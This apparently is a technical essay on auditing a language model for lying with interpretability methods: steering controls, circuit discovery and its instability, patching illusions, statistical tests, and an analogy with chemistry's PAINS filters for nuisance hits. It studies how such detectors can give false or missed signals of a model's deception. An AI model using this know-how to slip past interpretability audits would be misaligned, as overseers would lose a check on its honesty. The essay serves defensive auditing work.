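Damage to general ability can look like an improvement in behaviour. Suppose a model lies in 60 of the auditor's 200 scenarios and answers honestly in 140. When she steers it, it lies in 20, answers honestly in 80 and writes nonsense in 100. The rate of lying has dropped from 30% to 10%, but among coherent answers it is still 20%. Even the 20% figure may be misleading, since the scenarios most likely to elicit lies could also be the ones where the model breaks down first.

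Redundant pathways cause the opposite error by hiding a real effect. If either of two latents is enough to produce a lie, removing only one changes nothing, so an auditor has to remove both to see their role. The gradient can miss them too, because a small change in one latent makes no difference while the other is fully active. A dictionary of a million latents contains about 500 billion pairs, too many to test, but the auditor can instead remove groups, such as latents that have similar directions or tend to be active together.

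An ablation with no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a latent, because other components may be redundant with it. A positive result can also mislead, since patching part of an activation may work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Controls for steering and ablation

The basic control is to repeat the intervention in random directions with the same norm, as Anthropic did in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the latent has a larger effect than all 99 random directions tested, the p-value is 1/100. An ablation control has to match the size of the change on each token, since a latent that is active more often gets a larger total edit. Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the edit when comparing sets of latents, and the sets chosen by gradient still had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient.

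Random directions can be too weak a control. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given feature is typically about 0.016, so a push along the random direction barely changes the features the model uses. If latent 731,204 has a larger effect, that may show only that it lies along some direction that affects the model's behavior. A stricter comparison uses other latents from the same dictionary that are active about as often but have unrelated labels. If a latent for cookery reduces lying just as much, the auditor has learned little about deception.

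A dose-response curve repeats the test at several strengths, including pushes in the opposite direction. Damage tends to look the same whichever way the push goes, while a specific effect should reverse. If R₊, R₀ and R₋ are the rates of lying with a push towards the latent, no push and a push away from it, then

directional part = (R₊ − R₋) / 2

common part = (R₊ + R₋) / 2 − R₀

The table applies this to two invented latents.

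| | Push away | No push | Push towards | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First latent | 10% | 30% | 14% | 2 points | −18 points |
| Second latent | 18% | 30% | 40% | 11 points | −1 point |

An auditor who only pushed away from "deception" would prefer the first latent, because this cuts lying by 20 points. But pushing towards "deception" cuts lying almost as much, so nearly all of the drop is the common part. The second latent behaves as its label predicts. The split is less informative when the unsteered lying rate is close to 0% or 100%, because the rate can then move far in only one direction.

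A smooth curve doesn't rule out an artifact, though. PTC124 gave a good dose-response curve in the firefly assay because the amount of stabilised luciferase also depends on the dose.

Coherence checks measure the damage directly. The auditor can apply the same push while the model predicts ordinary text or answers unrelated questions, and have a reader who doesn't know the condition mark which answers make sense. She should do this and fix the strength before measuring the rates of lying, for instance at the largest push that lowers accuracy on the unrelated questions by less than two points. If she chooses the strength after seeing those rates, she is selecting among results again. Random directions need the same checks, since a latent that breaks the model more than they do could outperform them for that reason alone.

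### Which pairs of methods share the most

The table ranks three common pairings by how much the methods share, starting with the most. The ranking is a judgement based on how the methods work, since c has to be measured separately in each case.

| SAE latent paired with | What the two share | A false hit that could pass both |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe | Activations, a linear readout, and often the same labelled examples | A latent for "alleged", if the deceptive examples use the word more often |
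| A natural language explanation | Activations, the text, and language models' habits of description | A latent for talk about testing, read as awareness of being tested |
| A behavioural test | The model, and the scenarios unless someone writes new ones | A latent that responds to a quirk of scenarios in which the model also happens to lie |

A probe avoids the faults of the dictionary and its automatic labels, so it is useful against problems such as absorption. But it is a poor check on confounded examples, because it learns from the same contrast that put the latent at the top of the ranking. Training the probe on examples from another source would make it a more independent check than using a better classifier would.

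An explanation from a natural language autoencoder doesn't depend on the contrast, and the auditor can run the autoencoder on transcripts outside the screen. But the explanation still starts from the same kind of activation, and a language model still chooses the words. A latent labelled "being tested" could easily have been active on the two conversations about evaluation design that Anthropic's procedure flagged.

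A behavioural test doesn't use activations, so its main errors have other sources. For example, the model may recognise the test and behave well, or the grader may mistake a joke for a lie. The test addresses the claim about the model's disposition, so honest behaviour doesn't prove that latent 731,204 fails to represent deception. Ablating the latent during the test checks more directly whether it affects behaviour, but the test then depends on the dictionary again, because that is where the ablated direction comes from.

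An auditor can estimate how often two methods share false hits before relying on them together. She collects latents that she knows are false hits for the first method, such as ones that respond to accusations or to the word "fraud", and counts how many pass the second. Say 40 out of 100 do, and the second method passes 90% of latents known to track a comparable property. A pass then multiplies the odds that a latent tracks the property by 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, even if the second method rarely makes mistakes on latents picked at random.

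## False circuits

Even if latent 731,204 passed every test so far, the auditor would know only that one direction in one layer affects whether the model lies. To explain how the model produces the lie, she needs a circuit, because feature analysis describes activations in isolation, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

### How a program finds a circuit

Automated circuit discovery treats the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An edge means that one node's output is an input to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a common test model.

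A standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. A corrupted version of the prompt uses other names. The program then works in four steps:

1. It runs the model on the clean prompt x and the corrupted prompt x′, and records the signal Mₑ on every edge e.
2. It gives each edge an effect score, which is the change in some output Y when that edge alone carries its corrupted signal: S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)). Here Y could be the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".
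3. It averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges above a threshold.
4. It runs the surviving subgraph with the signals on all other edges replaced, and compares the output with the full model's. The result is the faithfulness score.

The replacement signals can come from another prompt (resampling), from an average over many prompts, or simply be zero.

Computing step 2 exactly takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because one backward pass per prompt covers all edges. It estimates the scores from gradients, as Guo and colleagues did for latents. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, which makes the estimate less local.

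### Counting subgraphs

A graph with m edges has 2ᵐ subsets of edges, so a graph with 20 edges has more candidate circuits than a million-latent dictionary has latents. A tiny network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 2×3 + 3×3 + 3×1 = 18 edges and 262,144 subsets. For GPT-2 small, the number of subsets has 9,781 digits.

Many of these subsets do not connect the input to the output, so they are not circuits. But even if only one subset in a billion reproduced a behaviour by accident, GPT-2 small would still contain more than 10⁹⁷⁷¹ accidental circuits for it. A discovery program avoids searching every subset by scoring edges one at a time. It returns one subgraph with a good faithfulness score, but that score does not show how many other subgraphs would have done as well.

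### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

In a very small network, researchers can check every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-edge network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each of the 85 circuits as an algorithm by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that respond to interventions the way the algorithm's intermediate steps should. This gave 159 perfect matches for two candidate algorithms.

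Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one interpretation.

These counts overstate how many different mechanisms there are. For another XOR network, the paper lists 24 interpretations of a single circuit. In some of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both inputs" and another computes "neither input". Two of these differ only in whether a later neuron computes the OR of those two outputs or just repeats the first. They would disagree only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which cannot happen on any input, so only an intervention could tell them apart. The four algorithms that matched this network perfectly are also all versions of "at least one, but not both".

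The location of the mechanism is less certain than the algorithm. Two neurons in the same network each fit the role of OR perfectly, so naming one of them as *the* OR neuron would be arbitrary. Naming the attention heads behind a lie in an audit may have the same problem.

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, though they give no count. These networks are not proper blank controls, because they do compute the gate and so must have some mechanism for it. The result shows that training does not create the ambiguity.

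Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so nobody knows how large the problem is there. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, until there were four. A language model also reuses its components for many tasks, which may rule out some explanations. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the redundant pathways of large networks allow more explanations.

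The auditor doesn't need a unique circuit if she only wants to predict when the model will lie. Any circuit that predicts well will do. But if she reports that the lie passes through particular heads, she has to test the rival circuits too.

### Circuits that change with the data and settings

When many circuits fit about equally well, small changes to the procedure can determine which one the program returns. In their study of EAP and its variants, Méloux and colleagues measured this with bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. They compared the edge sets E₁ and E₂ of two circuits with the Jaccard index:

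J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. Its average over three models and three tasks was 0.561. At that average, two 20-edge circuits would share about 14 edges.

Stability varied widely around the average. Circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small had an average J of 0.67 and gave a different answer from the full model on 11% of prompts. For the same task in two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, J was below 0.4, but the circuits' answers differed from the model's on about two-thirds of prompts. These circuits hardly explained the behaviour, so their instability is less surprising. The only perfectly stable circuit, for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, was a single edge.

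Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit needs a J of at least 0.8 to be called stable. Only the single-edge circuit met that standard under bootstrap resampling. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average J of 0.80, and drawing new prompts from a generator gave 0.79.

Changing the method can alter the resulting circuit more than changing the data does. One task gives the model a phrase about an event that began in, say, 1973, and the model must complete it with a later year. In the instruction-trained Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges. Another, which used a different replacement signal and the median score instead of the sum, gave a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges (J = 0.086) but performed about equally well, with errors on 19% and 20% of prompts. An auditor who tried only one combination would not have known that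 the other circuit existed.

The instability arises partly because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its mean, and that of the EAP estimate often exceeded its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this variation tenfold, so an edge far above the threshold should stay in the circuit. Edges near the threshold are included or dropped depending on which prompts are sampled.

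The circuits still overlap more than random ones would. Across 330 circuits found for the year task in GPT-2 small under varied settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and the most common one appeared in 92% of the circuits. An auditor could run the search under many settings and report how often each edge appears, which would separate the edges that appear consistently from those that depend on the settings.

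### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers use the faithfulness score to judge which circuit is better. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that the score depends on what replaces the missing signals. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and ask whether the score ranks circuits correctly.

One study compared pairs of circuits of equal size, found by the same method for the same task. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts. For the year task, it was the one with more correct answers. A pair was misranked if the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score. The table gives the share of pairs misranked on four tasks in ordinary language models. This share is the nearest thing to a measured error rate for automated circuit discovery.

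| Discovery method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC, which removes edges after testing them by patching | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Random guessing would misrank half of the pairs, so the scores with zero replacement are not much better than chance. The comparison favours resampling, though, because Geng and colleagues also used it to test the circuits on new prompts.

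With resampling, the wrongly preferred circuits were worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average, or one or two prompts in 100, so sampling noise may account for part of the 13% to 24%. Noise cannot explain the results of a separate experiment in which Geng and colleagues edited the known circuit for the year task. With zero replacement, the score misranked 53% of the edited pairs, and the better-scoring circuit was worse by 26 points on average.

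Their explanation is that replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit can therefore score well by tolerating the replacements, even if it doesn't do what the model does. To test this, they restored some of the original outside signals for 100 misranked pairs. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough. Because the search allowed up to 50 restorations per pair, the result is better evidence that altered inputs can produce the error than of how often they are its main cause.

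### Patching a direction the model does not use

Researchers often patch only one direction of an activation, because a component may carry several kinds of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's behaviour through a normally inactive pathway.

A component with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, illustrates the problem. h₁ is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later part of the model uses it. h₂ affects the output but is 0 on all ordinary text. The model chooses the name elsewhere. A Mary prompt therefore gives h_M = (1, 0), and a John prompt gives h_J = (−1, 0).

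To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher moves the John activation along v until its position in that direction matches the Mary activation's:

h_patched = h_J + v (v · (h_M − h_J))

- Along h₁ alone, the result is (1, 0). The output does not change, because the model ignores h₁.
- Along h₂ alone, the result is (−1, 0), since both prompts have the same h₂.
- Along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, the result is (0, 1). Now h₂ is 1, a value it never takes on ordinary text, and the output moves towards "Mary".

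The diagonal passes the patching test even though the model uses neither part of it to choose a name. It combines a direction that carries information without affecting the output with one that can affect the output but is dormant. If v makes an angle θ with the h₁ axis, the patch sets h₂ to sin 2θ. This value is largest at 45°, so a program that searches for the direction with the strongest effect will find this artifact.

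Ablation does not expose the false circuit, because removing the diagonal from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also activates h₂. Patching the whole component is a better check. It gives (1, 0) and has no effect, which makes the diagonal's effect suspect, since patching part of an activation should not normally have a larger effect than patching all of it. The auditor can also split the direction into the part that differs between the prompts and the part that later components read, and patch each separately.

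Makelov and colleagues argue that activations with thousands of dimensions are likely to contain suitable weakly active directions, and that the illusion can also occur when researchers patch several directions at once.

Wu and colleagues, who had developed a method that searches for such directions, published a reply in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they argued in part that the method's explanations are useful because they still allow researchers to predict and manipulate the model. The diagonal allows both, since its value distinguishes Mary prompts from John prompts and changing it changes the answer. An auditor who only needs to control the model could use it, but it would still be a false hit for the claim that the model uses the diagonal to choose names.

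### Tests with a stated null hypothesis

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the properties usually expected of a circuit into five statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two came from Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer, so they are known by construction. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the Mary and John circuit, the year circuit, an induction circuit that continues a sequence seen earlier in the text, and a docstring circuit that predicts argument names in Python documentation.

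| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the null must be | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Circuit and full model each win on roughly half the prompts (40–60%) | Retained | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | Scores without the circuit are unrelated to the full model's | Retained | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing this edge matters more than removing a random added edge over 90% of the time | Retained for every edge | Both compiled circuits, induction, perhaps docstring |
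| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Rejected | All four found in trained models |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejected | All four found in trained models |

The docstring entry is uncertain because the main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges were distinguishable from the random edges.

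The Mary and John circuit and the year circuit failed all three strict tests at the top of the table. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the first circuit's edges and 50% of the second's with little loss of faithfulness. But both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they clearly capture something. The table's version of partial necessity is the easiest test to pass, because it draws the random circuits only from parts of the model outside the circuit being tested. When Shi and colleagues drew them from the whole model instead, the docstring circuit failed.

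A circuit passes the strict tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Suppose a circuit outscores the full model on only 30% of prompts. The equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.44 with 10 prompts, so the circuit passes, but about 0.025 with 100 prompts, so it fails. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit, so an auditor who reports a pass should also report how large a failure the test could have detected with the data used.

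### Confidence that survives repeated checking

Researchers often watch a score while an experiment runs and stop when it looks good enough, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces that interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however often the researcher checks the score.

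The tighter of Asiaee's two versions works like a series of bets. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m. After n results B₁, …, Bₙ, each between 0 and 1, the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

The gambler chooses each stake λₜ using only earlier results. If m is the true average, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any value of m for which the capital reaches 20.

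Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the Mary and John task. A circuit's score was the share of the clean behaviour restored by copying its activations into a corrupted run. Certifying a recovery of at least 95% took 357 samples for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit. Both certificates are valid, so an auditor cannot use them to determine which circuit is the mechanism.

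A certificate also applies only to the stated kind of intervention. In a small image classifier, one simplified version of the network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

Choosing the best of K candidates requires a correction, and the simplest is to divide the permitted error probability δ by K. With a sample size fixed in advance, measuring an average to within ε then takes

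n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

prompts. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 prompts for one circuit, 2,816 if K is the number of edges in GPT-2 small, and about 4.5 million if K is the number of all its possible subgraphs. Testing the chosen circuit on fresh prompts brings the number back to 738. Chance is therefore a manageable problem even in this enormous search space. Asiaee is explicit that the method leaves open whether the score measures the right thing, so it offers no protection against a dormant pathway or a second circuit that fits equally well.

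### Models with built-in circuits

Models whose circuits are known in advance can serve as positive controls. Besides Tracr's compiled programs, these include InterpBench, a collection of small semi-synthetic models with specified circuits. Geng and colleagues ran their four discovery methods on ten of its tasks. On one task, the circuits from EAP gave the model's answer on only 26% of new prompts, while those from EAP-IG gave it on all of them, although both methods returned circuits the same size as the built-in one. A test like this can identify a poor method before an auditor relies on it.

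The same results show the limits of judging a circuit by its answers. The EAP-IG circuits matched the model's answers at least as often as the built-in circuit did on all ten tasks, and more often on nine. Since the circuits were the same size, any that scored higher must contain different edges. Some of these differences may be harmless, because Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing edge of each built-in component, even those that weren't needed. But a program that maximises agreement can also select edges outside the true circuit if they raise the score, so a benchmark should also count how many of the true edges the program recovers.

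Good results on these models may not carry over to larger ones. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 8.7% of the discovered pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the four tasks in ordinary language models. Those four tasks still have short, checkable answers and published circuits, whereas lying has no known circuit against which to check a candidate.

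## Filters for known nuisance hits

Counter-screens and orthogonal assays take work for every hit. It takes less work to check whether a hit belongs to a kind that has proved false before. Chemists have done this for years with lists of suspect molecular fragments, and they still disagree about how far to trust the lists.

### Six screens with one technology

The best-known list comes from an Australian institute that had screened the same library of 93,212 compounds many times. *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds (PAINS)* (Baell and Holloway, 2010) reviewed six of those screens. All six looked for compounds that stop two proteins from binding to each other, using AlphaScreen, a paired-bead method like AlphaLISA. A compound counts as a hit if it dims the light from the beads.

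If the six screens' hit lists were independent, few compounds would appear on several of them. The expected numbers in the table are based on that assumption and on the size of each list, which ranged from 746 to 14,745 compounds.

| Screens hit | Compounds | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73,164 | 62,600 |
| 1 | 12,077 | 26,400 |
| 2 | 4,689 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 1,220 | 260 |
| 4 | 915 | 8.5 |
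| 5 | 785 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 362 | 0.0006 |

Chance explains about nine of the 2,062 compounds that hit four or more screens. The others either interfere with the method or bind to many proteins, but some can still be useful. Baell and Holloway found one compound that had hit four of these six screens among the confirmed binders from about 30 of the institute's screens. Chemists had since improved it until it acted on its real target at a few nanomolar. To keep compounds like this one, Baell and Holloway called a compound problematic only if it hit at least four screens and also reduced the signal by more than 85% in one of them or more than 80% in two. They admit that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

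They then looked for substructures, fragments that many molecules share, and computed an enrichment value for each:

enrichment = (compounds with the fragment that hit 2–6 screens) / (compounds with the fragment that hit none)

The whole library scored 11%. Harmless fragments scored between 8% and 18%, and the first suspicious fragments Baell and Holloway tried scored between 41% and 625%. They aimed for at least 30% and ended up with 480 fragments, now usually called PAINS alerts. Sixteen of the alerts account for 4,703 of the 8,085 flagged compounds in the library. Another 409 account for 1,186, or about three compounds per alert.

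### What a match shows

Of the flagged compounds, 23% had hit four or more screens, compared with 0.2% of the rest. This makes the alerts look better than they are, because Baell and Holloway wrote them to catch the compounds that had hit that many screens. Even so, 39% of the flagged compounds had hit none of the six screens.

A match doesn't show why a compound causes trouble either. Light absorption probably explains few of the flagged families, because dyes that absorb the light AlphaScreen measures interfere in every AlphaScreen assay, and hardly any of the families hit all six screens consistently. Baell and Holloway concluded that many of the compounds probably react chemically with proteins, which could cause false hits with any technology. They had some evidence for this from a later screen that used a different optical readout. Fifty compounds passed that screen, a retest and a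 second assay with a third readout, and 40 of them carried an alert, compared with only about 9% of the library. So the flagged compounds are active well beyond AlphaScreen, but the 40 aren't necessarily false hits, since passing a second readout would normally count in a compound's favour.

In 2017, Capuzzi and colleagues checked the alerts against PubChem and found much less cause for concern. In AlphaScreen assays of the same type, 97% of the compounds with an alert were infrequent hitters, and across PubChem the alerts were not associated with higher activity. They also pointed out that 328 of the 480 alerts (68%) derived from four or fewer compounds. They found 109 of the alerts in 3,570 compounds that had never been active despite testing in many assays, known as dark chemical matter, and 87 approved drugs contained an alert. They warned against using the filters blindly and recommended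 orthogonal experiments instead.

Part of the disagreement is about concentration. Baell and Holloway screened at 25 to 50 micromolar, and they attribute much of the interference to those concentrations. At the more usual 10 micromolar, a weakly reactive compound may not interfere.

The two sides also measure different things. The critics mostly count how often a compound with an alert becomes a hit, but a chemist who already has a hit wants to know whether the alert makes it more likely to be false. *A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* shows how both sides can be right. In the first of its two libraries, 5.2% of the compounds with an alert were active, compared with 0.6% of the others. In the second, the rates were 2.2% and 0.5%. About 95% or more of the flagged compounds were inactive, as the critics would expect, but flagged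 compounds were still four to eight times as likely as the others to be hits.

*Large-scale bioactivity analysis of the small-molecule assayed proteome* found a milder difference in PubChem. Among compounds that had been active at least once, 85% of those with an alert had hit rates below 6.6%, and 85% of those without one had hit rates below 3.1%. The two groups overlap heavily. Gilberg, Stumpfe and Bajorath (2017) report in *Activity profiles of analog series containing pan assay interference compounds* that molecules containing the same fragment can have very different hit rates.

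An alert multiplies the odds that a hit is false by

P(alert | false hit) / P(alert | true hit)

Approved drugs give a rough estimate of how often alerts flag true hits, although they are hardly a random sample of such hits. Baell and Holloway's alerts matched 5.0% of 1,808 launched drugs, compared with 51% of the hits from an AlphaScreen run on another organisation's library. If nearly all of those hits were false, as is usual at that stage, an alert multiplied the odds of a false hit by about ten. At the drug company AstraZeneca, however, David and colleagues found that the alerts caught only 9% of the compounds known to interfere with AlphaScreen, and 1.5% of those that interfere with two fluorescence methods. These shares are close to the 5.0% for launched drugs, so there the multiplier would be near one.

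Defenders of the filters answer that flagged compounds should be tested, not automatically rejected. Eight journals of the American Chemical Society adopted roughly this position in 2017. According to *Biology must develop herd immunity against bad-actor molecules*, they require researchers to confirm a flagged compound's specific activity with at least two different assays. *The ChEMBL database in 2017* likewise advises against using structural alerts of any kind as a blanket filter, since about half of approved drugs match at least one. The drug company Eli Lilly uses a graded penalty instead of a simple yes or no. Ian Watson (2020), in *Lilly Medchem Rules*, recalls that the company adopted the graded penalty because its chemists could not agree about nitro groups.

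Baell and Holloway originally used the alerts more strictly, excluding every compound that matched one when they bought their next library of 136,203 compounds. Automatic rejection loses little at that stage, because vendors sell plenty of other compounds. Rejecting a hit is riskier, since it may be the only lead for its target. Baell and Holloway therefore suggested using the alerts to prioritize hits. For example, a compound that hits three screens is more plausibly genuine if it has no alert.

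Shortening the list solves only some of the problems. In 2018, Baell and Nissink reduced it to 13 widely recognised fragments, which removed the alerts based on a handful of compounds. But *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* found alerts in 12 essential medicines, and all 12 also match the short list.

### Learning from counter-screens

David and colleagues built their alternative from direct tests of interference. AstraZeneca had run many of its hits through an artefact assay, a counter-screen that leaves out only the target. For each assay technology, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the artefact assay's result from a compound's structure. When they shuffled the labels as a control, performance dropped to chance.

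Among compounds absent from its training data, the model identified about 36% of those that interfered, and 46% of its positive predictions were correct. These figures are modest, but in a direct comparison the model identified 35% of interfering compounds, while the PAINS alerts identified 4%. The comparison is slightly biased against the alerts, because a compound that reacts only with the target would pass the artefact assay, and AstraZeneca may already have removed many compounds that the alerts flag from its collection.

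The same study tested a frequent-hitter score, which ignores structure and measures how often a compound has been active in past screens. The score needed about 10 past tests per compound for two of the technologies, and about 30 for the third, to outperform the model. It cannot be calculated for a compound with no past tests.

Another approach tests the assay instead of the compound. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents a ready-to-screen plate of 103 compounds known to cause false readings. It includes five that form colloidal aggregates, four that bind metal ions, three metal salts and two luciferase inhibitors, along with drugs that disturb cells at screening concentrations. A hundred ordinary compounds would almost never include a true hit for a new target, so any activity on this plate is most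 likely interference, and the active compounds show which kinds of interference affect the assay. Baell coauthored the paper, and the set seems a better use of what he learned from PAINS than the full list of 480 alerts, because it tests the assay at hand.

### Latents that are active everywhere

Dense latents are the closest thing to PAINS in a feature dictionary. They are active on a large share of all tokens, often more than 10%, and are a nuisance in any ranking by average activation. If a latent's average is 2.0, a 5% change moves it by 0.10, more than the rise of latent 731,204 in the invented audit. Slightly longer answers could easily cause a change of that size.

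*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small and found that the two densest latents were always the same. One is more active later in a text, and the other is more active earlier. Many other dense latents came in pairs with almost opposite directions, and the less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. The paper suggested that training may have gone wrong, so that one latent had to cancel the other's stray activations.

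In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a training penalty to reduce dense latents, which makes sense if those latents are faults. A reader's comment on their post, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, objected that the latents might describe properties that are present on most tokens. In that case, splitting them into rarer latents could improve the interpretability scores while making the dictionary a less accurate description of the model.

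Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested where dense latents come from. They took a dictionary for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. Longer training did not eliminate them either. Dense latents therefore come from the model's activations, not from an accident of dictionary training.

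Sun and colleagues could explain some of the dense latents. Several track the position in a sentence, paragraph or text. In one late layer, 21 dense latents, a fifth of the total there, raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a certain letter. Others affect how uncertain the model is about its next token. Removing one of these changed the model's uncertainty much more than removing random latents did, so the model seems to use it.

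Some dense latents should worry an auditor because they appear to stand for whatever a text is about, so their meaning changes from text to text. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs, the output moved towards the meaning that the latent had in that text. A judge model found 2% to 5% of the results unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when it saw examples from other texts. An auditor could correctly label such a latent "deception" in a set of scenarios about fraud, then wrongly keep that label in an audit where the latent stands for something else.

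Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features, and that some lie in the right subspace but along the wrong axes. Consistent with the second possibility, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that a dictionary trained with a new seed finds the same subspace but not the same individual latents.

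The design of the dictionary also affects how many nuisance latents appear. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, forced every latent to be either on or off. The average latent became easier to interpret, but the number of uninterpretable latents that are active almost everywhere went up. Those extra latents came from the tool, since the model was the same. In a model that predicts protein structures, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band and moved its sampling to rarer ones. This is a sensible use of a labelling budget, but it leaves open whether the model uses the skipped latents.

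This dispute is much like the one over PAINS. If a latent has a high frequency, that is a good reason to distrust its label but not a good reason to delete it.

### A register for latents

The experiments above concern dense latents. An audit team could keep the wider register proposed below for its own screens, though the thresholds in it are invented.

| Kind of latent | How to recognise it | Test before dismissing a hit |
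|---|---|---|
| Dense | Active on more than 10% of ordinary tokens | Compare its effect on lying with that of other dense latents |
| Chat markers | Most of its activation falls on the tokens that separate turns | Keep the markers fixed and change only whether someone lies |
| Brackets and punctuation | Most of its activation falls on punctuation | Present the same text as plain prose |
| Word fragments | Most of its activation falls on one or two fragments | Insert the fragments into unrelated text |
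| Frequent hitter | Ranks high in many unrelated comparisons | Rerun the ranking where honesty cannot differ |

The last column is there because any of these latents could still matter. For example, the marker that opens the model's turn is the last thing the model processes before it starts to answer, so the activations there could well carry an overall assessment of the conversation, including whether to be honest.

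The frequent-hitter row needs a score, and chemistry offers two. The drug company GSK uses the share of assays in which a compound causes at least 50% inhibition, and computes it only for compounds tested in 50 or more screens, as Drug Target Review's *PAINS management* describes. The score in AstraZeneca's comparison also asks how surprising a compound's record is. For latents, suppose the auditor runs n comparisons that have nothing to do with deception, such as recipes against travel guides, and a latent lands in the top k of N latents h times. Its hit share is h / n, and the share expected by chance is k / N. The probability of doing at least this well by luck is

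P(h or more) = Σⱼ₌ₕⁿ C(n, j) (k/N)ʲ (1 − k/N)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j comparisons out of n.

If 40 comparisons each list the top 100 latents from a dictionary of a million, the expected share of lists in which a given latent appears is 0.01%. By chance, about 4,000 latents would appear in one list and about eight in two, and there is about a 1% chance that any latent would appear in three. If latent 731,204 appears in 14 lists, its share is 35%, or 3,500 times the expected one. Its ninth place in the deception audit is therefore not very informative, because it also ranks high in comparisons on other topics, such as recipes.

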